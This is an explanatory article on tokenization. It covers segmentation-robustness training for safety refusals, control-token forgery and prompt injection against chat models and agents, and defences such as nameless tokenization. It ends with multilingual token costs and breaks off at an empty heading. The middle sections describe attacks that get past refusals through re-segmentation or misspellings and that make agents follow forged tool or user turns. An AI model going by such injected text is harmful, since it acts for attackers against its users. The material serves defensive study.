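*BPE-Dropout* (2019) randomly skips merges during training. At each step, the tokenizer lists the merges it could apply, drops each one with probability *p*, usually 0.1, and applies the highest-ranked merge that remains. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, "hug" can be hug, h|ug or h|u|g. With probability 0.1, the tokenizer drops the merge of u and g, which leaves three letters. Otherwise it forms "ug", then drops the merge of h and ug with probability 0.1. The result is hug 81 percent of the time, h|ug 9 percent and h|u|g 10 percent. After training, the model uses ordinary BPE.

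Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) introduced StochasTok, which starts from the canonical token sequence. It picks a token at random, replaces it with two vocabulary entries that spell the same string, and repeats. By default, it attempts one split for every ten tokens. The method needs only the vocabulary, not the merge rules, so it works with any tokenizer. Sims and colleagues gave a small model trained this way six segmentations of "The chef sighed and put the", and it continued five of them with "dish on the table". The same model trained on canonical segmentations gave a different continuation nearly every time. In the StochasTok model, the internal vectors for different segmentations of a word also grew more alike from layer to layer.

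Steger and colleagues found that StochasTok can't produce some valid segmentations. Because it always splits one token into two, it can't turn "revolution" into re|vol|ution when neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. They proposed uniform sampling instead, which makes all segmentations with a chosen number of changes equally likely.

Steger and colleagues compared the methods on the word games. With one split for every ten tokens during fine-tuning, random segmentations lowered accuracy by 11.7 points after StochasTok training and by 4.8 points after uniform sampling. With five times as many splits, both losses were below one point. When segmentations were chosen to mislead the model, accuracy was as high as 69.6 percent after uniform sampling, compared with 6.1 percent after canonical training. Uniform sampling seems to help because it covers more segmentations. When the researchers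 restricted a uniform sampler to segmentations that StochasTok could also reach, it did not significantly improve on StochasTok.

BPE-dropout helped too, but its strength is harder to control. On one example sentence with *p* = 0.5, it added from 6 to 44 splits. Sims and colleagues also object that it can produce pieces outside a trained model's vocabulary. That depends on whether the tokenizer keeps its intermediate entries, and Steger and colleagues used BPE-dropout with the vocabularies of Llama 3 and Qwen3.

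### Why the answer should stay canonical

These methods can re-segment the whole text, including the part the model learns to predict. Wolf and colleagues prove that this has a drawback, and that re-segmenting only the prompt avoids it.

A language model's training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct tokens. Let *X* be a text and *T* a segmentation drawn at random from the distribution *q*. *P*(*T*) is the probability the model gives to that token sequence, and *P*(*X*) is the sum over all sequences that spell the text. The average loss then splits into three parts:

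$$\mathbb E[-\log P(T)]=\mathbb E[-\log P(X)]+\mathbb E[H(q(\cdot\mid X))]+\mathbb E[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid X))].$$

The first part measures how well the model predicts the text itself. The second is the entropy *H* of the tokenizer, meaning how unpredictable its choice of segmentation is. The third, a KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for segmentations are from the tokenizer's. Training can reduce the third part to zero but cannot reduce the second.

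Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to "hug" as the next word. With a canonical tokenizer, its lowest possible loss on that word is zero. If the tokenizer picks each of the three segmentations equally often, the lowest loss is log 3, or about 1.10. With BPE-dropout at *p* = 0.1, it is about 0.62. To reach this minimum, the model must give each segmentation the same probability as the tokenizer does, so it learns to generate non-canonical segmentations in addition to reading them.

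Both effects show up in practice. Steger and colleagues pretrained a small model using StochasTok with one split for every two tokens. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on canonical text was 53.06, compared with 29.77 after ordinary pretraining. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo with StochasTok at several strengths. The share of generated tokens that departed from the canonical segmentation was 42 percent at the highest strength and 92 percent at a lower strength. When they re-segmented only the prompt, the share stayed below 0.1 percent.

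The second result covers this prompt-only case. Let *Z* be the prompt, $t^Z$ a random segmentation of it, *X* the answer and *c*(*X*) its canonical segmentation. The true distribution of answers is μ. The loss on the answer is then

$$\mathbb E[-\log P(c(X)\mid t^Z)]=H_\mu(X\mid Z)+\mathbb E[\mathrm{KL}(\mu(\cdot\mid Z)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid t^Z))]+\mathbb E[-\log P(c(X)\mid X,t^Z)].$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer once the prompt is known. The other two reach zero if the model assigns the right probability to every answer and always writes the answer in its canonical segmentation. The tokenizer's entropy doesn't appear because the segmentation of the prompt is random and carries no extra information about the answer. The lowest attainable loss is therefore $H_\mu(X\mid Z)$, the same as in ordinary training.

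This result shows that an optimal model can answer the same way under every segmentation without predicting less well, but a real training run with limited data can still make a model worse at other things.

### Consistency training step by step

Wolf and colleagues used this principle to develop a fix. Their consistency training teaches a model to respond to a re-segmented prompt as it already responds to the same prompt in its canonical segmentation.

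1. Make two copies of the safety-trained model. The reference stays frozen, and training changes only the student.
2. Draw a prompt from a mixture of ordinary instructions and harmful requests. In the main run, 1,547 of the 5,600 draws were harmful.
3. Give the reference the canonical prompt and let it write up to 128 tokens. For a harmful request, this is normally a refusal.
4. Draw eight random segmentations of the prompt. On average they had 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical version. The markers around the prompt stay unchanged.
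5. Give the student each version of the prompt, followed by the reference's answer in canonical form. At every position in the answer, compare the student's probabilities for the next token with the reference's, and add up the differences.
6. Keep the two segmentations with the largest totals, and adjust the student to reduce its disagreement on those two and on the canonical prompt.

For a segmentation $t_i$, a canonical prompt $t_c$ and an answer *y* of *L* tokens, the total in step 5 is

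$$d_i=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid t_c,y_{<j})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid t_i,y_{<j})\big),$$

and the loss in step 6 is the average of three such totals, one of them for the canonical prompt. Including the canonical prompt keeps the student's ordinary behaviour in place. Nobody has to write model answers or label the prompts, because the reference supplies the target. Selecting the two worst segmentations saves computation but made no detectable difference to robustness.

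Wolf and colleagues also tried two variants. One uses only the tokens the reference generated, not its full probabilities. The other does not use the answer and instead trains the student to match the reference's internal activity at the end of the prompt, at every layer.

The table gives the results for OLMo-2-7B. Attack success is the share of 200 held-out harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer, with segmentations chosen separately to attack each model. The next column shows how often the model refused safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The last three columns show changes in accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

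| Training | Attack success | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.065 | 0.597 | 0.823 | 0.682 |
| Reference's answers, canonical prompts only | 0.325 | 0.102 | −0.020 | −0.042 | −0.067 |
| StochasTok on prompt and answer | 0.205 | 0.108 | −0.094 | −0.173 | −0.176 |
| Prepared answers, re-segmented prompts | 0.020 | 0.235 | −0.058 | −0.128 | −0.185 |
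| Consistency, written tokens | 0.030 | 0.085 | −0.006 | −0.064 | −0.059 |
| Consistency, full probabilities | 0.020 | 0.068 | −0.039 | −0.033 | −0.046 |
| Consistency, internal activity | 0.038 | 0.064 | −0.042 | −0.047 | −0.124 |

All three forms of consistency training reduced attack success by roughly a factor of ten or more. The differences between them are too small to support a ranking, since repeated runs of the internal-activity variant alone ranged from 0.010 to 0.080. Fine-tuning on prepared answers protected the model equally well but reduced accuracy more. Its high refusal rate on safe prompts may be partly due to chance, because two further runs gave 0.092 and 0.110.

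After this training, the refusal signal also persisted for nearly all the attacked requests. The frozen probe, fitted before the training, classified 58 of the 63 requests as harmful in the full-probability model and 62 in the internal-activity model, compared with 20 in the original. A model whose activity had shifted towards "harmful" for every prompt would produce the same numbers, but it would presumably also refuse many more safe prompts, which neither of these models did.

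The training mixture needs both harmful and benign requests. Training on benign prompts alone only reduced attack success to 0.315. It removed about three quarters of the last-layer distance between the internal activity for re-segmented harmful requests and the activity for their canonical segmentation, but the refusal probe still detected only a third of the attacked requests. A general tolerance of unusual segmentations is therefore not enough to protect refusals. The model trained on harmful requests alone refused 46.5 percent of ordinary instructions.

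The segmentations also have to be fine enough. When Wolf and colleagues used StochasTok's milder splitting on the prompts, attack success was 0.165 instead of 0.020. Extra segmentations also can't replace a varied set of prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B, they cut the number of prompts to an eighth and drew eight times as many segmentations of each. Attack success rose from 0.022 with the full set to 0.206, in tests that sampled several answers per request. It was lower, at 0.060, when they drew no extra segmentations. The form that matches internal activity both at the end of the prompt and along the answer was much less sensitive to the number of prompts.

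Smaller models' scores fell more. Training on full probabilities lowered Llama-3.2-3B's IFEval score by 21.6 points, and matching internal activity at the end of the prompt lowered its MMLU score by 29.3 points. Matching internal activity also lowered Gemma-3-4B's GSM8K score by 54.1 points, which would make the model useless for many purposes.

### Misspellings and other attacks

If models treat unusual segmentations as misspellings, training on one should help them handle the other. Wolf and colleagues tested this by replacing eight random characters in each harmful request and letting the tokenizer segment the result as usual. The original OLMo model gave unsafe answers to none of the correctly spelled requests but to 19.5 percent of the misspelled ones.

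Consistency training on full probabilities reduced the share of misspelled harmful requests answered unsafely to zero, and training to match internal activity reduced it to 1.0 percent, although neither model had seen misspelled prompts in training. Refusals of misspelled ordinary instructions stayed the same, so the models weren't refusing everything with a typo, but refusals of misspelled safe prompts that resemble harmful ones rose by 6.4 points. Including harmful requests in the training mixture mattered here too, as the model trained only on benign prompts answered 26.5 percent of the misspelled harmful requests unsafely, more than the original model.

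Results for attacks that change the text in other ways are mixed. One of these, BEAST, appends a string of tokens to the request. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Model | No extra training | Full probabilities | Internal activity at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.410 | 0.225 | 0.170 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.465 | 0.735 | 0.245 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.655 | 0.816 | 0.455 |

Training on full probabilities made two of the three models more vulnerable to this attack. Matching internal activity at the end of the prompt helped all three, but it also reduced the smaller models' accuracy more than any other variant. Against a third attack, which edits characters deliberately instead of at random, training on full probabilities helped all three models, though on OLMo it only lowered the attack's success from 0.500 to 0.416. Matching internal activity helped Llama and OLMo but raised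 the attack's success on Gemma from 0.085 to 0.155. A developer who adopts consistency training would have to repeat the tests for other attacks, because a gain on segmentation may not carry over.

### Who can choose the segmentation

A service that accepts only text runs its own tokenizer, which always produces the canonical segmentation, so its users can't choose a different one. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers, or use a service whose programming interface accepts token numbers, can choose any segmentation by giving the model the token numbers directly.

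Such a service can fix this without retraining by decoding the numbers it receives into text and encoding the text again. In the notation of the first section, it replaces a sequence *t* with τ(κ(*t*)), which is canonical whatever the customer sent.

The developer of an open-weight model can't add this step for the people who download it, so any protection has to be in the weights, where later training can weaken it. When Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on ordinary instructions with prepared answers, attack success rose from 0.400 to 0.500, although the training data contained nothing harmful. Finely re-segmenting the instructions during the same kind of training lowered attack success to 0.330. A team that adapts an open model can therefore make the model's refusals more fragile without noticing. Neither re-encoding nor a text-only interface protects against misspellings, because a misspelling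 changes the text itself, and with it the segmentation.

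## Control tokens and the line between instructions and data

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of token numbers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes how messages are converted into this sequence. The application supplies a list of messages, each with content and a role, usually system (for the developer's directions), user or assistant. A chat template, a formatting script that comes with the model, joins the messages and inserts control tokens to mark where each one starts or ends and who wrote it.

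In one of the guide's examples, the system message tells the model to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template puts a system marker before the first message, a user marker before the question, and an end marker after each. It then adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it the model may continue the user's question instead of answering.

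Newer models have more roles. Agents, which are models that call other programs, have a tool role for what those programs return, such as a web page or an email. Developers train models to give system messages priority over user messages and to treat tool output as data with no authority. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in this data. Control tokens are supposed to mark where the data begins and ends.

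### One marker, two encodings

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. In real assistant turns, the opening marker is a single reserved token, number 32001. The tokenizer can also encode the same characters as six ordinary tokens: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958.

By default, the tokenizer produces 32001 wherever those characters occur, including inside a user's message or a web page. Anyone who controls some of the text can therefore write a turn boundary that the model can't distinguish from a real one. Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who called this "equivalent to SQL injection attacks". If a program pastes a visitor's text into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases, the visitor can type the character that ends the quoted text and then add another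 command. In both cases, one parser handles trusted structure and untrusted content in the same string. The standard fix for databases is to send the command and the data separately.

This also complicates the re-encoding step that protects refusals against unusual segmentations. If a service decodes the six tokens to text and re-encodes that text with default settings, it gets 32001, a control token the customer never sent.

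### How many tokenizers are exposed

Since August 2023, Hugging Face's software has had an option to encode control markers in text as ordinary tokens. Willison expected the function that applies the chat template to handle the problem too, but wanted confirmation. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested both on the 256 models that had a chat template, control tokens and a loadable tokenizer, out of the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. All 256 tokenizers turned a marker typed in a user's message into a control token, and 99.6 percent also did so when the message passed through the template function. With the option switched on, 56.6 percent still produced at least one control token.

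The option affects only entries the developer has declared special. Many developers declare the markers for turns but not those for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. In the audit, 84.7 percent of Qwen tokenizers remained open to forgery with the option on, but none from Meta, Google or OpenAI did. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models. The gap is a risk for agents because they read untrusted text between tool markers.

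### What the control token adds to a forgery

A forged boundary might work because of the control token or because the text looks like a boundary. Zhan and colleagues separated these explanations by keeping the text constant. They placed a forged turn in a simulated tool result, with an instruction to call a harmful tool, and encoded its markers either as control tokens or as ordinary tokens. Splitting the markers into ordinary tokens makes the sequence longer, so they split words elsewhere in the control-token version until the lengths matched. The table shows how often the model called the harmful tool in 400 cases.

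| Model | Control tokens | Same text, ordinary tokens | Role labels in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

On three of the four models, most of the attack's success depended on the control tokens. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which recognised the forged turn from its text, apparently by reasoning about it. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the model's reasoning, the attack's success rate with ordinary tokens fell to 35.8 percent, about 50 percentage points below the rate with control tokens.

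Their explanation is that control tokens appear only at real boundaries in chat training, so the model learns to treat a control token's vector as a signal that a new turn has begun. To test this, they replaced only the vector at each forged marker in Llama-3.1-8B. The attack still succeeded in 96.1 percent of cases with the vector of a different control token, but in 58.4 percent with the average vector of the marker's ordinary pieces. In all three pairs of models they compared, the chat-trained version also favoured control tokens more strongly than the base version.

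Splitting the markers is a weaker defence against an attacker who adapts to it. Zhan and colleagues searched for other spellings that avoid the reserved numbers, and the attack success rate with the best one came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the rate without a defence.

### Removing the text form of control tokens

Besides splitting a marker, a developer can delete it, mask it with a placeholder, or escape it by substituting similar-looking characters. Escaping has to suit the markers. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines the assumption that the HTML escaping in a web templating engine also protects prompts. HTML escaping changes angle brackets but not square brackets, so markers written in square brackets pass through unchanged.

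Nameless tokenization, which Yang and colleagues proposed in September 2026, gives control tokens no text form. Common tokenizers look for control markers in a separate table before they run BPE on the rest of the text. The method copies the tokenizer but leaves this table empty. The copy has the same vocabulary and merge rules, but no string encodes to a control token.

To build a prompt, the program first fills the chat template with placeholders instead of messages. It finds the markers that the template itself wrote and inserts their numbers directly. The copy then encodes everything else, including the messages. If *E* is this encoder and *C* is the set of control tokens in the template, then

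$$E(t)\cap C=\varnothing\quad\text{for every text } t.$$

Mistral's *Control Tokens* describes the same principle. The company's first tokenizer encoded its instruction markers as ordinary text, so users could type them too. Later versions insert the markers' token numbers directly, and according to the documentation the markers exist only as numbers. Yang and colleagues could still forge turns in Ministral-3-8B, a recent Mistral model, under standard tokenization. The principle protects a model only if the software that loads the tokenizer applies it.

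Yang and colleagues tested the guarantee on 16,415 altered marker strings, with changes to capitals, spacing, invisible characters and Unicode forms. The share of strings that produced a control token was 27.3 percent without a defence, 5.1 percent with the standard option and 0.0 percent with nameless tokenization. These figures don't measure how often attacks succeed. The first is well below 100 percent because many alterations stop a string from matching. Filters that search for the markers also blocked every string, but they do this by changing the text.

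Yang and colleagues measured this drawback in five models with 8 to 31 billion parameters: Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-20B. The ordinary tasks were 296 items on classifying sentiment, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and finding answers in a passage. In another 200 items, the model had to copy, identify, count or redact markers in a block of text.

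| Treatment of markers in messages | Ordinary tasks correct | Marker tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 8.5% |
| Strip | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Mask | 89.0% | 23.0% |
| Escape | 88.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless | 88.9% | 59.9% |

On the ordinary tasks, all five treatments gave the model identical token sequences, so the small differences are noise from GPT-OSS-20B, whose output varies slightly between runs. The marker tasks are hard under standard tokenization partly because copying a marker means producing a control token, which ends the model's turn. These tasks matter to a programmer who asks a model to debug chat software, but the test doesn't show how common such requests are.

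### How many attacks this stops

Yang and colleagues also measured how often the models followed an instruction injected at the end of a user's message. The models followed it in about 62 percent of cases without a forged turn boundary before it, and in 99.9 percent with one. Nameless tokenization reduced the higher rate only to 92.8 percent, so the look of the boundary added about 30 points and the control tokens added about 7. With a second, differently worded instruction, the control tokens added nothing on average.

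Zhan and colleagues found gaps of nearly 60 points on three models, probably because they put the injection in a tool result. Instructions normally appear in the user's message, so models often follow them there without any forgery. Yang and colleagues' other tests fit this explanation. When they used the system message to warn Llama-3.1-8B to treat the user's message as data, the bare instruction worked in 4.1 percent of cases and a forged turn in 98.3 percent. Nameless tokenization cut the forged turn's success rate to 50.0 percent. On Qwen3.8-27B, without the warning, it cut the success rate of forged tool results from 66.2 to 14.5 percent.

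Nameless tokenization raised the success rate of forged system turns from 46.9 percent under standard tokenization to 68.0 percent. Without control tokens, the injected instruction stays inside the user's turn, where some models seem more likely to follow it. Stripping the markers did better than nameless tokenization against forged user turns, with 74.6 percent success, because it also removes the text that looks like a boundary.

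### Text that sounds like the user

The look of a boundary can matter this much because models don't rely on control tokens alone to work out who is speaking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured this with probes. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in the markers for five roles and trained a probe to recover the role from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same for every role, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers. For a token *t* with internal activity $h_t$, they define

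$$\text{Userness}(t)=P(\text{user}\mid h_t),$$

and they score the other roles in the same way.

They then applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85 percent for the reasoning role, 83 percent after they removed all the markers, and 85 percent when they marked the whole conversation as user text. Across four models, user-style text averaged 76 to 88 percent Userness even when the markers labelled it as tool output.

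The scores also predict whether an attack works. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, injected commands with the lowest Userness succeeded 2 percent of the time, and those with the highest succeeded 70 percent of the time. A separate experiment shows that style itself has an effect. Ye and colleagues added to harmful requests some text that imitated a model's private reasoning and argued for compliance. When they reworded this text to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. They later reported that leading closed models now mostly resist this attack, apparently because the models have learned not to rely on text that resembles their reasoning.

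Models also use cues other than style. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a snippet came from a tool result. Misleading content rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake boundaries did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content.

Forgeries that combine both cues are very effective, even when the tokenizer encodes the fake markers as ordinary text. Edelman and colleagues compared how often models carried out a task when it was hidden in a tool result and when the user asked for it directly.

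| Model | User asks | Forged in tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Three of these models gave the forgery about as much authority as the user's own messages. The test favored the attacker, who could insert any text without the tool filtering or escaping it.

A model could tell who is speaking by finding the last real control token and reading the role next to it. In ordinary training conversations, style, layout and control tokens nearly always indicate the same speaker, so a model can do well without learning this rule. Training against known forgeries doesn't necessarily teach it either. When Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B against misleading content, the model remained vulnerable to most fake boundaries, and training against fake boundaries gave no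 protection against misleading content.

Models do represent more than surface format. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) kept a command the same but varied whether it served as an instruction or as data, and whether it was in quotation marks. A probe trained on examples that linked role to format could still separate instructions from data when that link was reversed, scoring about 0.92 (0.5 is guessing). As with the refusal probes, however, the model may not act on this information.

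Some defences therefore work inside the model. The server tracks which tokens came from a tool, so Edelman and colleagues use probes to flag tool output that the model represents as user text. In their tests, the probes separated clean from forged tool output almost perfectly, but they can't detect injections that don't impersonate anyone. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead puts five new special tokens before the input and optimises only their vectors. On the largest benchmark, handwritten injections then succeeded in 0.24 percent of cases. Automatically optimised attacks still succeeded in 48.8 percent of cases, down from 95.2 percent.

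### Protecting the tokenizer file

Keeping instructions separate from data also requires an intact tokenizer file. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* warns that this file is plain text, which makes it much easier to alter than the model's weights, and that hundreds of models may use the same tokenizer. In its example, "deny" has the token ID 9772 and "allow" has 3499. If someone changes the entry for "deny" to 3499, a user who types "deny all unauthorized users" sends the model an instruction to allow them. A similar change can corrupt the output after the model has computed the right answer. The attacker needs write access to the file, so this attack would normally follow another break-in.

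NVIDIA recommends versioning and auditing the tokenizer like any other part of the software, and verifying it when the application loads it. Checking only the stored copy isn't enough, because an attacker may have pointed the application to a different file.

Logs should record token numbers as well as text. In NVIDIA's example, a log of the user's text would contain "deny", but decoding the logged number 3499 with a trusted copy of the tokenizer would give "allow". Token numbers also show whether a marker in a web page reached Phi-3 as the control token 32001 or as six ordinary tokens, which you can't see from a text log.

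## Why the same text costs more in some languages

Most companies that sell access to language models charge by the token. They also use tokens to measure a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The same message can take several times as many tokens in one language as in another. In September 2026 the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research published a study of this "tokenizer tax". One example sentence in the study takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam, a language of southern India, and 78 in Amharic, a language of Ethiopia.

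The ratio to English is called the token premium. For a language ℓ, Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, computes it from a set of sentences that exist in both languages:

$$P=\frac{\text{total tokens of the sentences in }\ell}{\text{total tokens of their English versions}}.$$

The example sentence has a premium of 26/13 = 2 in Malayalam and 78/13 = 6 in Amharic. At the same price per token, sending it in Amharic costs six times as much as in English.

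### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that translations of the same text could differ in token count by a factor of up to 15, which affects prices, waiting times and the room left in the context window. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) examined in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* whether charging by the token is fair to users of commercial models.

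Newer tokenizers have reduced most premiums, but unevenly. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Between OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer and its 2024 one, the premium for Hindi fell from 5.41 to 1.53 and the premium for Tamil from 9.55 to 2.31. The premium for Amharic fell only from 9.99 to 6.76.

Serval measured tokenizers in wide use in 2026, using 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations. The table shows some of the premiums.

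| Tokenizer | French | Chinese (simplified) | Arabic | Hindi | Tahitian | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o200k | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 2.08 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.73 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 1.66 | 4.56 | 2.34 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.95 | 1.70 | 2.90 | 2.36 | 6.46 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Mistral Tekken | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.84 | 2.27 | 14.32 |

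French needs 31 to 58 percent more tokens than English, yet its token count still ranks between 9th and 24th lowest of the 124 translations. The median translation needs 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer.

The newest models still need more tokens for some languages than for others. Silfverström (2026) ran 3,000 sentences through twelve of these models for *The Nordic token tax*, a company test published in November. Swedish took 32 to 68 percent more tokens than English, and Finnish took up to twice as many as English.

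### Why a lower premium can still mean a higher bill

A premium compares two languages on one tokenizer, so it doesn't show which provider is cheaper. Claude is the clearest case. Anthropic doesn't publish the tokenizer of its current models, so Serval used the company's free counting service, which Anthropic describes as an estimate. These are the counts for 1,000 sentences that exist in both languages:

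| Tokenizer | English tokens | French tokens | French premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Tekken | 23,868 | 29,707 | 1.24 |
| Llama 3 | 23,219 | 35,162 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 36,578 | 52,059 | 1.42 |

Claude has a lower French premium than Llama 3, but its tokenizer splits all text into smaller pieces, so even the English version takes more tokens on Claude than the French version takes on Llama 3. For the French text to cost the same on both, a Claude token would have to be about a third cheaper. Serval concludes that providers should be compared by the price of a whole document.

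A tokenizer can also have low premiums because it handles English badly. Câmara, who runs a company that develops language models, reports that Tucano, a Brazilian tokenizer built from Portuguese, has lower premiums than six global tokenizers for 11 of 13 Latin-alphabet languages of the Global South. Its premium for Guarani is 1.61, compared with 2.11 for the best of the other six. But Tucano uses only 0.64 times as many tokens for a Portuguese text as for an English one. It needs unusually many tokens for English, which lowers the premium of every other language. The ratios alone can't show whether a Guarani text takes fewer tokens on Tucano than on OpenAI's tokenizer.

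### Longer texts and more bytes

Some of the difference arises before the tokenizer does anything. Serval splits the French premium into two factors:

$$P=\frac{\text{characters}_{\text{fr}}}{\text{characters}_{\text{en}}}\times\frac{\text{tokens per character}_{\text{fr}}}{\text{tokens per character}_{\text{en}}}.$$

The French translations are 1.18 times as long as the English originals, and they use between 1.11 (Tekken) and 1.33 (Llama 3) times as many tokens per character. A tokenizer that used the same number of tokens per character in both languages would still give French a premium of 1.18. Serval points out that this is not a minimum, because a tokenizer could make up for the extra length by learning longer French tokens. The length also depends on the translator. Câmara found premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 for two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the same declaration on the same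 tokenizer.

The next difference comes from the three bytes that UTF-8 needs for a Hindi or Shan character. The byte premium is the number of bytes a text needs in one language divided by the number its English version needs. It measures the text encoding and is the same for every tokenizer. For Shan, a language of Myanmar, it is 3.94. The token premium follows from it:

$$P=\text{byte premium}\times\frac{\text{bytes per token}_{\text{en}}}{\text{bytes per token}_{\ell}}.$$

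Suppose English tokens average four bytes and the tokenizer has learned no merges at all for Shan, so that every byte becomes a token. The premium is then 3.94 × 4, or about 16, roughly the size of the largest differences that Petrov and colleagues found. To bring Shan level with English, its tokens would have to average about 16 bytes, or five characters. (A model that reads raw bytes has no merges in either language, so its premium is the byte premium itself.)

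### The share of the training corpus

Hindi has a premium of 1.34 on Gemma 3 and 4.56 on Qwen3. The length and encoding of a Hindi text don't depend on the tokenizer, so this gap must come from how the developers built the two vocabularies.

A language that makes up little of the corpus gets few long entries in the vocabulary. In Silfverström's example, "meeting" is one token in GPT-6.1's vocabulary, and its Swedish translation "mötet" is two, mö|tet. Serval's table fits this explanation, since French takes the fewest tokens with a French company's tokenizer, and Chinese with those of two Chinese companies. But the table can't confirm it, because the developers don't publish their corpora.

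Serval therefore trained BPE tokenizers with 50,000 entries on 48 million bytes of European Parliament proceedings, varying only the share of French.

- With no French in the corpus, the French premium was about 1.82.
- With 25 percent French, it was 1.17.
- Going from 25 to 75 percent reduced the French token count by only another 2.3 percent and raised the English count by 3.8 percent.
- At the French end of the range, the premium fell to about 0.75, because English had become expensive.

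A modest share of the corpus was enough for most of the gain. But the result covers only two languages, which share an alphabet and many words, while a commercial tokenizer has to fit many more languages, plus computer code, into one vocabulary.

A language's share of the training corpus doesn't fully explain why the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on 300 megabytes of text in a single language. Even among tokenizers with the same algorithm and vocabulary size, token counts for the same translated text varied widely across languages.

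The best predictor of a language's token count was the overlap between the tokens in its training text and those in the test text. This overlap accounted for 24 percent of the variation, which suggested that unsuitable training text might be causing the high counts. Arnett and colleagues therefore retrained the tokenizers for seven languages with high counts, using text that matched English text in content. Token counts changed by only about 1 percent on average. However, this was a weak test because the new text did not significantly increase the overlap.

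### Spaces, accents and alphabets

Another predictor was the proportion of spaces in a language's text, which accounted for 16 percent of the variation. Because ordinary BPE does not merge across spaces, a text needs at least one token per word, however large the vocabulary is. Languages differ greatly in how much meaning they put into a word. Arnett and colleagues mention a word of Eastern Canadian Inuktitut that means "They wanted to catch a walrus", which takes six words in English.

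Other pre-tokenization rules do more damage in some scripts. Many tokenizers split text at punctuation and other symbols. In Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala, the rules can treat part of a written character as such a symbol and split the character, and later merges cannot rejoin the pieces.

A shared alphabet lets a small language benefit from larger ones. According to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the coalition's study, Asturian does fairly well although it has few speakers and is missing from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Asturian is spoken in northern Spain, uses the Latin alphabet, and resembles Italian and other Romance languages that Common Crawl covers.

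A language written in the Latin alphabet can still have a high premium. Yoruba, a West African language, uses accents to mark tones and puts dots under some letters. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 short texts from Python programming lessons into five languages. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yoruba had the highest premium of the five, 2.37, while Bengali, which has its own script, had 1.56. The Yoruba figure is less certain because the researchers used machine translation and checked it only for obvious errors. Câmara measured a higher Yoruba premium, 3.14, on the Universal Declaration. In Tahitian, people often write the glottal stop as an apostrophe, and Serval found that this breaks words into many pieces.

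### Price, context and speed

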